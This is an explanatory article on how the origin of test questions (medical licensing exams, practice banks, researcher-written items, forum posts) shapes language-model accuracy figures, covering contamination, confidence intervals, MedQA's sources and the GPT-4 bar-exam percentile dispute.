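# Where the questions used to test language models come from, and what that does to an accuracy figure

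## What an accuracy figure estimates and why the source of the questions matters

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models medical, legal and programming questions, and researchers test how often the answers are right. Most tests consist of a list of questions and their correct answers, and the result is the percentage the model gets right. What that percentage means depends on where the questions came from. Some come from licensing examinations and the practice material companies sell for them, some from the researchers who run the test, and some from web forums and advice sites where members of the public ask for help.

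An *item* is one question together with its *answer key*, which is either the answer that counts as correct or a list of criteria for grading a response. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items for comparing models. The *source* of an item covers who wrote it, why, and where and when it appeared.

### How test questions get into a model

A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Training on trillions of tokens gives the model grammar, factual knowledge and some ability to reason. It also enables the model to reproduce certain passages, especially ones that occur many times. The algorithm treats an exam question followed by its answer the same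 way as an encyclopedia article, so training on the question makes the correct answer more probable after it.

Training sets are enormous, and public descriptions of them are vague. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages the company's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. The main places crawled include document-sharing services and community sites, where copies of exam papers and forum threads tend to be found. OpenAI says its crawler is not designed to get past paywalls, so a question bank behind a login has some protection until a subscriber posts the questions elsewhere.

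Outsiders cannot search this training data for a particular item. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of such disclosures, found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers also did not say which dated version of Common Crawl they had used. Some developers do remove training text that matches known tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes such a filter for a training stage of 100 billion tokens, more than a fifth of them from Common Crawl.

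The *training cutoff* is the date after which a developer says little or no data entered a model's training. It is less exact than the term suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the specification page for that model, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a separate "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page puts the reliable knowledge cutoff at February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for that model mentions some data from as late as July. A question posted in June 2026 therefore falls after Opus 5's knowledge cutoff but before its latest training data, which complicates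 any test that relies on dates.

### From marked answers to an estimate

To get an accuracy figure, a researcher runs the model on every question, compares each answer with the answer key, and divides the number right by the number of questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this for fourteen models on four medical benchmarks. One benchmark, MedQA-USMLE, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus got 1,205 of them right, or 94.66%.

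Few readers care about those 1,273 questions in particular. They want to know how the model would do on other questions like them. The 94.66% then serves as an estimate of something nobody has observed: the share of some larger population of questions that the model would answer correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption explicit by supposing that the items are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Call the true mean score in that population μ and the observed mean s. Then s estimates μ, and when every item scores either 0 or 1, the standard error for n independent items is

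SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval is s ± 1.96 × SE. For Qwen 3.7 Plus the standard error is √(0.9466 × 0.0534 / 1273) = 0.0063, which gives an interval from 93.4% to 95.9%. (Nananukul and Kejriwal report 93.3% to 95.8%.) If someone drew many such sets of 1,273 items and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain μ.

The same data can also be used to estimate accuracy on the benchmark's questions alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account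 for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission matters because a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance, according to *evalci* (2026), the paper on a software library for such tests.

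Even when computed properly, the interval accounts only for the luck of which items ended up in the set, not for the choice of population. Miller assumes the items were drawn at random, but most benchmarks were not built that way. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of benchmarks, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a score on them would not predict performance on the same problems with larger numbers.

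More items do not help with this. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, assembled 326,100 medical questions. At that size a score near 82% has a margin of about 0.13 points either way, if the items are independent. But 99.9% of the questions are in Chinese, and nearly all come from Chinese physician examinations. One model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, averaged 81.8% across all the datasets and reached 97% on the US licensing questions. Both figures can be correct, because they concern different questions. (The US questions come from a public benchmark, so their difficulty may not account for the whole gap.)

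The interval also doesn't account for errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of the items, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, whether the test has a hundred items or ten thousand. Finding these errors requires inspecting the items. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve models in their main comparison missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and they selected for closer inspection those where at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Some of these questions may just be hard, but that kind of agreement is a good reason to recheck the key.

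Finally, an accuracy figure does not show whether the model had already seen the questions, because it is calculated only from ones for correct answers and zeros for incorrect ones. A model can get the same 1 by working through the case or by recalling a web page.

### Representativeness and contamination

The source of a set of items can create two problems, which are easy to confuse but can occur separately. One is representativeness, which concerns the questions the set stands for. The other is *contamination*, the presence in the training data of a test item or equivalent text.

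Uncontaminated test questions need not represent what most people ask. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on sequestered data, which developers cannot access, and NIST (2026) gives a lower risk of contamination as a reason. Researchers and domain experts may contribute the datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*. If a geneticist contributed unpublished questions about reading DNA sequences, a high score would be good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, but almost no evidence about the quality of its advice on a child's fever.

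A random sample of one year's posts to a large public health forum would be the reverse case. It would represent what people ask on that forum very well, but the posts and replies have been on the open web since people wrote them. Developers crawl community sites, and AIAL points to a 2025 lawsuit in which Reddit accused Anthropic of scraping users' comments to train Claude. A tester would have to assume that part of the sample was in the training data and could not find out which part.

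Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Unpublished questions have to come from someone who writes or withholds them, and that person's choices shape the set. Questions that people ask of their own accord are often public before researchers collect them.

### How much recall adds to a score

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Take a benchmark of n items and suppose that the model recalls a share c of them from training. On those items its accuracy is m, which may fall short of 1 because recall can be partial. On the other items its accuracy is p. Suppose also that the recalled items are no easier or harder than the rest, so that without recall the model would have scored p on them as well. The expected number of correct answers is (1 − c)np from the unseen items plus cnm from the recalled ones. Dividing by n gives the reported accuracy:

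A = (1 − c)p + cm

*Inflation* is the reported accuracy minus the accuracy the model would have on equivalent unseen items, which here is p:

A − p = (1 − c)p + cm − p = c(m − p)

The fraction of items recalled, c, may be much smaller than the fraction present in the training data, since a page that occurs once may leave no usable trace. A quarter is a reasonable value to try. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices of medical questions and had them reconstruct the hidden question. The two best models succeeded on 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions. Reconstruction is a proxy for recall and can't establish whether a model recalled any particular item. A model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive choices, and it may fail to reconstruct a question that was in its training data.

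With c = 0.25, p = 0.70 and m = 0.95, the reported accuracy is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.7625, which is 6.25 points above the true 70%. On 1,273 items, the 95% interval would run from 73.9% to 78.6%, which excludes the true accuracy.

A stronger model with p = 0.94 and m = 0.99 scores 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.9525, an inflation of only 1.25 points. The inflation is smaller because recall can raise the score only on items the model would otherwise get wrong, and a stronger model has fewer of those. Since m cannot exceed 1, inflation cannot exceed c(1 − p). At p = 0.94, that limit is 1.5 points when the model recalls a quarter of the items and 6 points when it recalls all of them.

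Contamination still matters for the best models. In both examples, recall hides about 21% of the errors the model would otherwise make (6.25 points out of 30, and 1.25 out of 6). The leading models also have similar scores. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the top four on MedQA-USMLE span 0.7 points, less than the 1.25 points that recall adds in the second example.

Weak models have more room to gain from leaked questions. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, trained two versions of a small Mistral model, one of them on leaked items from MMLU, a benchmark of general and professional knowledge. The clean version scored 45.1% on those items, and the contaminated version scored 89.2%. With these values for p and m, a model that recalled a quarter of a benchmark would gain 11 points of accuracy.

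The formula's weakness is that it assumes the recalled items are as difficult as the others. If they aren't, the p in c(m − p) has to be the accuracy the model would have had on the recalled items without recall. With true overall accuracy still at 70%, c = 0.25 and m = 0.95, inflation is 1.25 points if the recalled items are easy ones on which the model would have scored 90%, and 13.75 points if they are hard ones on which it would have scored 40%.

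Removing the recalled items does not correct the accuracy figure when those items are the hard ones. The remaining items are easier than the full set, and the model scores 80% on them, ten points above its true accuracy. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, found the same pattern with pairs of models whose training differed only in whether it included test items. In their simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, removing the contaminated items was enough when contamination was random. When the hard items were contaminated, they also had to estimate what the model would have answered without contamination.

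### Three kinds of source

Most benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues combined several sources, and only 33.6% relied on a single one. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 43.3% included items their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human examinations and other existing material, and 31.2% included items generated by language models. Reusing items also carries over any flaws in the earlier benchmark.

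Sources also differ in whether anyone knows how people perform on the same questions, and a score is hard to interpret without that information. For MedQA-USMLE, Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a pass mark of about 60% and an expert score of 87%, so a score of 94.66% can be compared with both. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review included a comparison with a human baseline. The table gives the typical case for each kind of source, but exceptions are common.

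| Source | Who writes the item | Who checks the key | Do human scores exist? | When does the item become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing examinations and question banks | Examiners or professional question writers | The examining body or the publisher, before use | Usually, as pass marks or candidates' results | When the owner releases it or somebody copies it; sometimes never |
| Researchers | The benchmark's authors or experts they recruit | The authors, sometimes with a second expert | Only if the authors test people too | Usually when the authors release the benchmark |
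| Web forums and patient advice sites | Patients, relatives and other members of the public, or site editors | Nobody at first; researchers or clinicians add a key later | Rarely | The day somebody posts it, often long before the benchmark exists |

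## Licensing examinations and commercial question banks

A licensing examination decides who may practise a profession. Much of the research on medical questions refers to the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which future doctors take in three parts called Steps. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards run the examination, and private companies sell practice questions in the same format. Researchers often call both "USMLE questions", but only the official questions go through the checks that give the examination its authority.

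### How examiners make a question

*Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (*Journal of Medical Regulation*, 2009) describes how the exam's questions are written. Staff first search the existing questions for topics with too few. Committees of physicians and other experts then write questions to fill the gaps, about 50 per member each year. Editors tidy the wording and remove flaws that would help a candidate who is good at tests but doesn't know the medicine. At a three-day meeting, the writers read their questions aloud, and the committee accepts, rewrites or deletes each one. It typically accepts 90% or more.

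Accepted questions don't count towards anyone's result yet. The NBME mixes them, unmarked, into real examinations, where at least 200 candidates answer each one without knowing that it is on trial. Dave Johnson, speaking for the USMLE (2021), said that every scored question has gone through such a trial. It yields two statistics. Difficulty is the share of candidates who answer correctly, and it generally has to lie between 30% and 97%. Discrimination measures whether candidates with high overall scores get the question right more often than candidates with low ones. A wrong answer key tends to show up in the second statistic, because the strongest candidates then pick a different option from the "correct" one. (Nananukul and Kejriwal's search for doubtful keys worked in much the same way, with models in place of candidates.)

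A second committee reviews the remaining questions, and reviews each again after three years. NBME (2026) describes essentially the same sequence today, with more than 400 experts on its committees. The NBME eventually retires questions that go out of date as medicine changes, according to its *Journey of an Item* (2026).

Some examiners also rely on complaints from candidates. The American Board of Pathology, which certifies specialists, sends a question back to its committee if four candidates flag it, according to *The birth, life, and death of a cytopathology board examination question* (Wu, Nayar and Procop, 2025). German medical students can formally challenge questions after their state examinations. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,680 question slots from 24 examinations and removed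 the 2.5% that the examiners had invalidated despite earlier expert review, which left 7,485.

For human candidates, all this work secures an answer key that many people have tested and a known difficulty, which lets examiners assemble different versions of the examination that are about equally hard. It also supports a pass mark. For the USMLE, panels of doctors and teachers estimate how likely a "minimally proficient" candidate is to answer each question correctly. They then see how real candidates did, revise their estimates, and judge a fresh set. The simplest way to turn such estimates into a provisional pass mark is to average them. If the panel's estimate for question i is qᵢ, the expected score of a borderline candidate on n questions is

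(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

Three questions with estimates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an average of 60%. Replacing the last question with one estimated at 0.7 raises the average to 70%. The committee also considers surveys on acceptable failure rates and trends in candidates' results before it sets the mark. But the mark applies to a particular set of questions and doesn't automatically carry over to another set on the same subject.

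### Official questions, practice banks and recalled questions

Examination questions for testing a model come from several kinds of sources, which differ in who writes the questions and how easily they end up on the open web.

| Material | Who wrote it | How public it is |
|---|---|---|
| Live secure items | The examining body's committees | Candidates see them only in the examination |
| Retired items | The same committees, in earlier years | The owner decides: some bodies post whole past papers, others release little |
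| Official sample sets | The examining body | Usually free on its website |
| Commercial practice banks (AMBOSS, UWorld, Medbullets) | Writers and editors working for the company | Mostly for subscribers, with some free questions |
| Recalled items | Examiners wrote the originals; candidates reconstruct them from memory | Often on forums and in shared files, against the examiners' rules |

A practice bank imitates an examination, but its publisher may have other aims as well. The company Rosh Review says its bank also covers topics that matter in practice, whether or not they come up in the examination. Examiners may try to keep their question writing separate from commercial preparation. Wu and colleagues report that the American Board of Pathology bars its question writers from producing preparation material for six years after they leave the committee. In Germany, however, paid preparation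 services reproduce the official examination questions under licence from the examining body.

Some questions from subscription banks are also public. Medbullets posted links to some of its questions on X, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) used those links to collect 308 items. Official sample questions are even easier to get. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) took theirs from PDFs on the USMLE website for *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*.

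Questions that candidates reconstruct from memory after an exam are the least reliable material. A candidate may misremember a detail that determines the answer, and usually has to supply the correct answer as well. These reconstructions can also put a question on the web while it is still in use and its owner considers it secret.

### Where MedQA and MedMCQA came from

MedQA, on which Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.66%, is one of the most widely used tests of medical knowledge in language models. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, says in its abstract that the questions came from professional medical board examinations. It later says that they mix real examinations with mock tests, and it lists the source websites only in an appendix. The American questions were scraped from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three providers of study material,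 none of which is the examining body. The mainland Chinese questions came from the site of Offcn, a commercial training company, and the Taiwanese questions came from the government's examination website.

The 12,723 American questions are therefore practice questions. A site may have copied a few official questions, but Jin and colleagues trace none of the 12,723 to the NBME.

Later papers disagree about where the American questions come from, and most are wrong. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) describes them as historical USMLE questions. Nori and colleagues say they come from the licensing examinations, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, repeats the claim. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, name the NBME as the source. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024), in *BioMedLM*, write of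 USMLE questions found on the web, which is right about the location but wrong about who wrote them. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) comes closest to the original appendix, describing "USMLE-style questions" from various question banks.

The mistake matters because it leads readers to assume quality control that MedQA never had. No NBME committee approved these answer keys, and no trial on 200 candidates supported them. Any checking was done by the companies themselves. Jin and colleagues asked two doctors to look at 100 American questions, but only to judge whether a collection of textbooks held enough evidence to answer them (it did for 88). They describe no separate check of the keys.

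To stay within fair-use law, they also shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each American question, which left four. The deletion makes the test slightly easier. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 62.5% with four options and 60% with five. A five-option version also circulates.

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) state more openly that MedMCQA, a larger benchmark from India, has a mixed origin. They advertise more than 194,000 entrance-examination questions. Of the 193,155 in the final version, 182,822 come from mock tests and online test series that they found on websites and in books. These form the training set, which is used to teach models. The other two parts consist of real examination questions, with 4,183 from the NEET PG examination for development and 6,150 from the AIIMS PG examination for the final test.

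The AIIMS PG and NEET PG examinations rank doctors who already hold a medical degree for places in postgraduate courses. They are not licensing examinations, so they set no standard of safe practice for a model to meet. The 90% that Pal and colleagues give as the average mark of "merit candidates" therefore compares a model with the top candidates. A score should also be labelled as development or test, because MedMCQA takes the two sets of questions from different examinations. Bolton and colleagues report 57.3% for their model as a development score in the abstract and as test accuracy in a table.

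The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of questions. Nearly all of MedQA's American questions are *vignettes*, short descriptions of a patient's case that end in a question. Jin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each region and found 98 vignettes in the American sample, 25 in the one from mainland China and 31 in the one from Taiwan. The American questions average 117 tokens, while MedMCQA's average about 13, and many of these short questions ask for a single fact.

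### The case for official examinations

Bi and colleagues argue most explicitly for testing models on official examinations. National authorities commission the questions and medical professionals review them at length, so the content is relevant and the wording is sound. The examining body supplies the answer key, whereas keys written by crowd workers or a language model may contain errors. The Chinese examinations they use also range from an entry-level licence to the highest clinical grade, which lets them compare a model's results across levels of seniority.

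Licensing examinations have several advantages as a source of test questions, including easy marking that leaves little to dispute. Thousands of people have answered the same questions, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. The syllabus also covers what a profession has agreed its members should know, which is not true of most question lists that researchers write themselves.

The argument applies only to questions that really are official. Bi and colleagues say that all of theirs are, but they took their American licensing questions from MedQA and describe their Chinese sources as a combination of released practice materials and past examinations. One model's 97% on "the USMLE" is therefore a score on fewer than 453 practice questions. Relying on an examining body's authority requires tracing the questions back to that body.

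### From a pass to competence

A reported pass on a medical examination shows that a model has the competence a pass certifies in a doctor only if the model took the actual examination, the pass mark applies to its score, the questions cover that competence, and a pass means the same for a model as for a person.

In most studies the model answered practice or sample questions instead of sitting the examination, and usually only questions that consist of text. Pal and colleagues removed every question that depended on an image or a table. The USMLE encourages its writers to include pictures with a large share of their questions, and it began adding sound and video clips in 2007. Step 3 also includes computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient.

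The usual pass mark of about 60% doesn't strictly apply to MedQA either, because it is for the real examination, whose panels never judged MedQA's questions. Jin and colleagues gave no human score, because candidates' results vary so much. A model that scores 95% would still pass after any plausible correction. But some models from 2022 and 2023 scored between 50% and 65%, so a correction could change whether they "passed".

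Coverage is a more serious difficulty. A multiple-choice question can only test what fits the format. USMLE vignettes follow a standard order of age, sex, place of care, complaint and duration, then history, findings and test results. The candidate therefore doesn't have to take the history, examine the patient or set aside most of the irrelevant information, which is a large part of the work in a clinic. *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the cases in its own field's licensing examination are static, so they can't test whether a model revises its judgement as information arrives, adjusts treatment to the patient's response, or explains a prognosis to a patient. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally, but the point about the format applies to Western medicine too.

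Selecting questions by difficulty narrows the coverage further. A question that 97% or more of candidates get right in the trial generally doesn't enter the scored pool, because it does little to tell them apart. So the examination largely leaves out what practically every medical student knows, and a model could be missing some of it. Models and students differ in which questions they find hard. On the German examinations, Cirkel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 to 0.33 between question difficulty for students and for models, where 1 would mean the same order.

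Even full coverage of medical knowledge would leave the last assumption, that a pass means the same for a model as for a person. People who pass the USMLE have also spent years on hospital wards. Licensing boards require a medical degree and supervised training as well, and they use the examination to supplement their own judgement. Write K for the knowledge that the examination tests and W for the skills that people learn on the wards. The chance that someone who passed has both is

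P(K and W | pass) = P(K | pass) × P(W | K, pass)

Suppose both factors on the right are 0.95 for medical graduates. Their product is about 0.90, so a pass is good evidence of competence. But the second factor, P(W | K, pass), is high because graduates have trained on hospital wards. A language model has not, so its value for this factor is unknown, and a higher examination score does not help to establish it.

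For a model, P(K | pass) may be lower too, if it can find the right option without the knowledge. Griot and colleagues tested this with questions about an invented organ, the "Glianorex". Nobody could have learned its physiology, and two physicians each scored 27%, about what guessing gives. The models averaged 64%, so they must have picked up cues in the wording or the options. It is less clear how far this applies to real examinations, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions. The NBME's editors also look for such cues, though they did not edit MedQA's questions.

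As Bi and colleagues conclude, a high score is evidence only of medical knowledge and structured reasoning, and any use in patient care would need its own trials. A failing score is probably more useful, because a model that fails on text alone lacks knowledge that a doctor needs.

### The bar examination dispute

A claim that a model did better than most candidates also needs a suitable comparison group. The best-known dispute about this comes from law. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, then its newest model, had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. The company put this at around the 90th percentile.

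Eric Martínez re-examined GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). That percentile appeared to be based on results from a February sitting in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below candidates in general. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile of July candidates, at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, and at the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

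All of these comparisons used the same GPT-4 score, 298, which was a passing score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice part but questioned how the original team had graded the essays. Although GPT-4 is long out of date, its drop from the 90th percentile to the 48th without a single changed answer is a good reason to ask who the other candidates were.

### The saturation of MedQA

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of MedQA's American test questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The last results table in *MedQA* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, is dated 16 April 2026 and has OpenAI's o1 in first place with 96.52%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new releases.

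Its stated reason is that almost all recent models score over 95%. That is a slight exaggeration, since only 13 of the 95 entries in the table do, and GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are not among them. But the table no longer separates the top models. The first eleven are within 0.71 points of each other, and a score at this level on Vals AI's 2,000-question baseline has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way.

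The leader, o1, is also a model from 2024, ahead of GPT 5.4 and other much newer systems from the same company. The few questions that the best models still miss probably include a good number with doubtful keys or more than one defensible answer, so the order at the top probably depends on whose answers happen to match the key rather than on medical knowledge.

Vals AI says that MedQA has been public since 2020, so developers may have trained on it. The questions were on practice sites before then, and Jin and colleagues released 10,178 of the 12,723 American questions specifically for training models.

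## Questions written by the researchers

Researchers write their own questions, or recruit experts to write them, mainly so that the questions won't be in any model's training data. At the time of the test, the exact wording exists only in the researchers' files, so a model can't have memorised it. Writers can also cover topics that no examination includes, and ask for written answers instead of multiple choice.

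### New wording and old facts

A newly worded question can still ask about a published fact. In one study from 2023, a physician asked, "What are the first-line treatments for Stage IA mycosis fungoides?" Perhaps nobody had typed that sentence before, but treatment guidelines for this skin lymphoma give the answer, and a model that has learned them can reply without having seen the question. That is fair in a test of medical knowledge, since doctors also answer from remembered guidelines, but the score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a fact it could not have read.

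Some writers make the answer new as well. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, whom they asked for problems with answers that nobody could look up or easily guess. Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed part of it. One moved a published calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four, which gives a different number by a known method. The test was for AI agents, which are models that can write and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems with web access and 92% without it. Many problems need formulas that the question doesn't supply, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

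### Thirty-three physicians question ChatGPT

The mycosis fungoides question comes from Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*. They invited 59 physicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and 33 of them, from 17 specialties, wrote questions for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each physician was asked to write six questions, three with a yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answer and three that needed a description or a list. Within each group of three, the physician labelled one question easy, one medium and one hard.

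The physicians were instructed to write questions with clear, uncontroversial answers that were in published guidelines and had not changed since the start of 2021, to allow for ChatGPT's training cutoff. The study therefore deliberately used new wording to test old facts. The physicians also agreed not to try their questions on ChatGPT first. One researcher entered each question in a new chat, asking ChatGPT to be specific and follow any applicable guidelines, and the physician who had written the question graded the answer.

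The accuracy scale ran from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). A score of 3 meant an answer was about equally right and wrong, and a 5 meant it was nearly all correct. Two senior authors added two more sets of questions and graded those themselves.

| Question set | Writers and graders | Questions | Median accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 specialties | 33 physicians, each grading their own | 180 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
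| Melanoma and immunotherapy | Two senior authors | 44 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Ten common conditions | The same two authors | 60 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| All | | 284 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The figure usually quoted is the median score of 5.5 out of 6 on 284 questions. The abstract attributes all of the questions to the 33 physicians, but the two senior authors wrote 104 of them, and without those the median is 5.0. The median also doesn't show how much the scores varied. Of the 180 answers in the largest set, 71 scored a perfect 6 and 36 scored 1 or 2.

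Eight to 17 days later, the researchers asked 34 of those 36 badly answered questions again. Twenty-six answers improved, seven stayed the same and one got worse, and the median rose from 2 to 4. Goodman and colleagues suggest that updates and user feedback had improved ChatGPT. That may be part of the reason, but the scores would probably have risen anyway, because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time and some of the 36 presumably scored low by chance. If someone rolls a die 180 times and rerolls only the 1s and 2s, the average of those rolls goes from 1.5 to about 3.5, even though the die hasn't changed. The mean score on the repeated questions rose from 1.6 to 3.9, which is still below the 4.4 of the full set.

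To find out whether ChatGPT had improved, the researchers would also have had to repeat the questions it had answered well. They did this once, putting all 44 melanoma and immunotherapy questions to GPT-4 about 90 days after the first round, and the mean score rose from 5.2 to 5.7. This is much better evidence of progress, although it compares two models rather than one model at two dates.

### Weaknesses of home-made questions

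Only ChatGPT took the Vanderbilt test, so we can't tell whether a family doctor would beat its mean score of 4.8 out of 6. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues, 2026) put 40 questions about a stomach-reducing operation to seven chatbots and to a group of 15 surgeons, trainee surgeons and general practitioners. On a scale from −1 to 3, the chatbots averaged 2.55 and the doctors 1.92. The comparison is uneven, because the doctors answered aloud in Persian while the chatbots wrote in English. The graders also gave "I don't know" a −1, the same mark as a harmful answer.

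The difficulty labels in the Vanderbilt study are only the question writers' opinions. ChatGPT's mean score in the largest set was 4.6 on easy questions and 4.2 on hard ones, a gap that chance could explain. Among questions with a yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answer, the median score was higher on hard questions than on medium ones, 5 against 4. The physicians may have misjudged the difficulty, or people and models may find different questions hard, as with the German examinations. An examining body could use candidates' results to tell which explanation is right.

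Question sets written by researchers also tend to be small, because experts' time is expensive. The 60 questions on common conditions include only six per condition, so one answer changes the accuracy for that condition by about 17 percentage points. The overall score on the 50 physics problems is also imprecise. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to just under 100% (by Wilson's method, which suits scores near 100%). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly, and its score of 92% falls inside that interval. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once in each test condition, which adds noise.

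The most serious weakness is that one person often writes the question, decides what is correct and grades the answer. A Vanderbilt neurologist asked how long a patient should take two anti-clotting drugs after a stroke caused by a narrowed brain artery. ChatGPT first answered at least a year, and the neurologist scored it 1. Eleven days later it answered at least 90 days, with longer courses for some patients, and the neurologist scored it 6. Another neurologist might have scored the two answers closer together, but none of the 180 answers in that set had a second grader.

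Two graders scored the senior authors' sets. For the accuracy of the melanoma answers, the preprint, Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023), *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, reports a kappa of 0.3, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The journal article reports 0.7. It uses a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one grader chooses 5 and the other 6, and this probably explains much of the difference. Weighting is reasonable on a six-point scale, but the lower figure shows that two specialists in the same field often chose different grades.

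### Selecting for success and selecting for failure

Researchers also decide which questions to leave out. Izadi and colleagues collected 200 questions from social media, patient forums and the websites of surgical societies, then cut them to 40. They say that, unlike earlier researchers, they chose questions that chatbots could realistically be expected to answer correctly. They reasoned, sensibly, that general questions are the ones patients take to the internet. But choosing questions this way makes a high score likely, and 76% of the chatbots' answers received the top mark.

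Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions. The University of Sydney (2026) describes it as designed to probe what today's AI systems cannot do. The organisers tried submitted questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer.

Such rules can change a score considerably. Suppose a physician writes 1,000 questions. On half of them a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, and on the other half 50% of the time, so its accuracy is 70%. If the physician can tell which half the model does better on and uses only that half, the model scores 90%.

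Now suppose the physician asks the model every question once and keeps only those it gets wrong. About 50 questions remain from the first half and 250 from the second, and the model's score on them is zero. On a second attempt it would get about 45 of the 50 and 125 of the 250 right, or 57%, without having improved. Early gains on a filtered benchmark can therefore come from the same effect as in the Vanderbilt re-test. A model with different weaknesses would also have an advantage over the one used to filter the questions.

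These figures are all correct, but only the 70% describes the questions the physician set out to ask. Chandra and colleagues tried to get a figure close to that kind. They asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of, but didn't drop a problem because an AI had solved it. They report higher pass rates on their set than on some other physics benchmarks, even though their own problems seem more advanced to them, and they suspect that some of the other benchmarks mark answers inaccurately.

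### Wrong keys in expert-written sets

Keeping only the questions that models fail also collects wrong answer keys. Let e be the share of submitted items with a wrong key, and a the model's accuracy on the sound items. A model that answers a wrongly keyed item correctly gets no credit for it, so practically all of these items survive the filter, along with a share 1 − a of the sound ones. Among the surviving items, the share with a wrong key is

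e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of the submitted answer keys are wrong and the filtering model answers half the questions correctly, about 10% of the keys that survive filtering are wrong. If the model answers 90% correctly, the share is 34%. Expert review can remove some of these questions, but a more accurate filtering model leaves a larger share of them to find.

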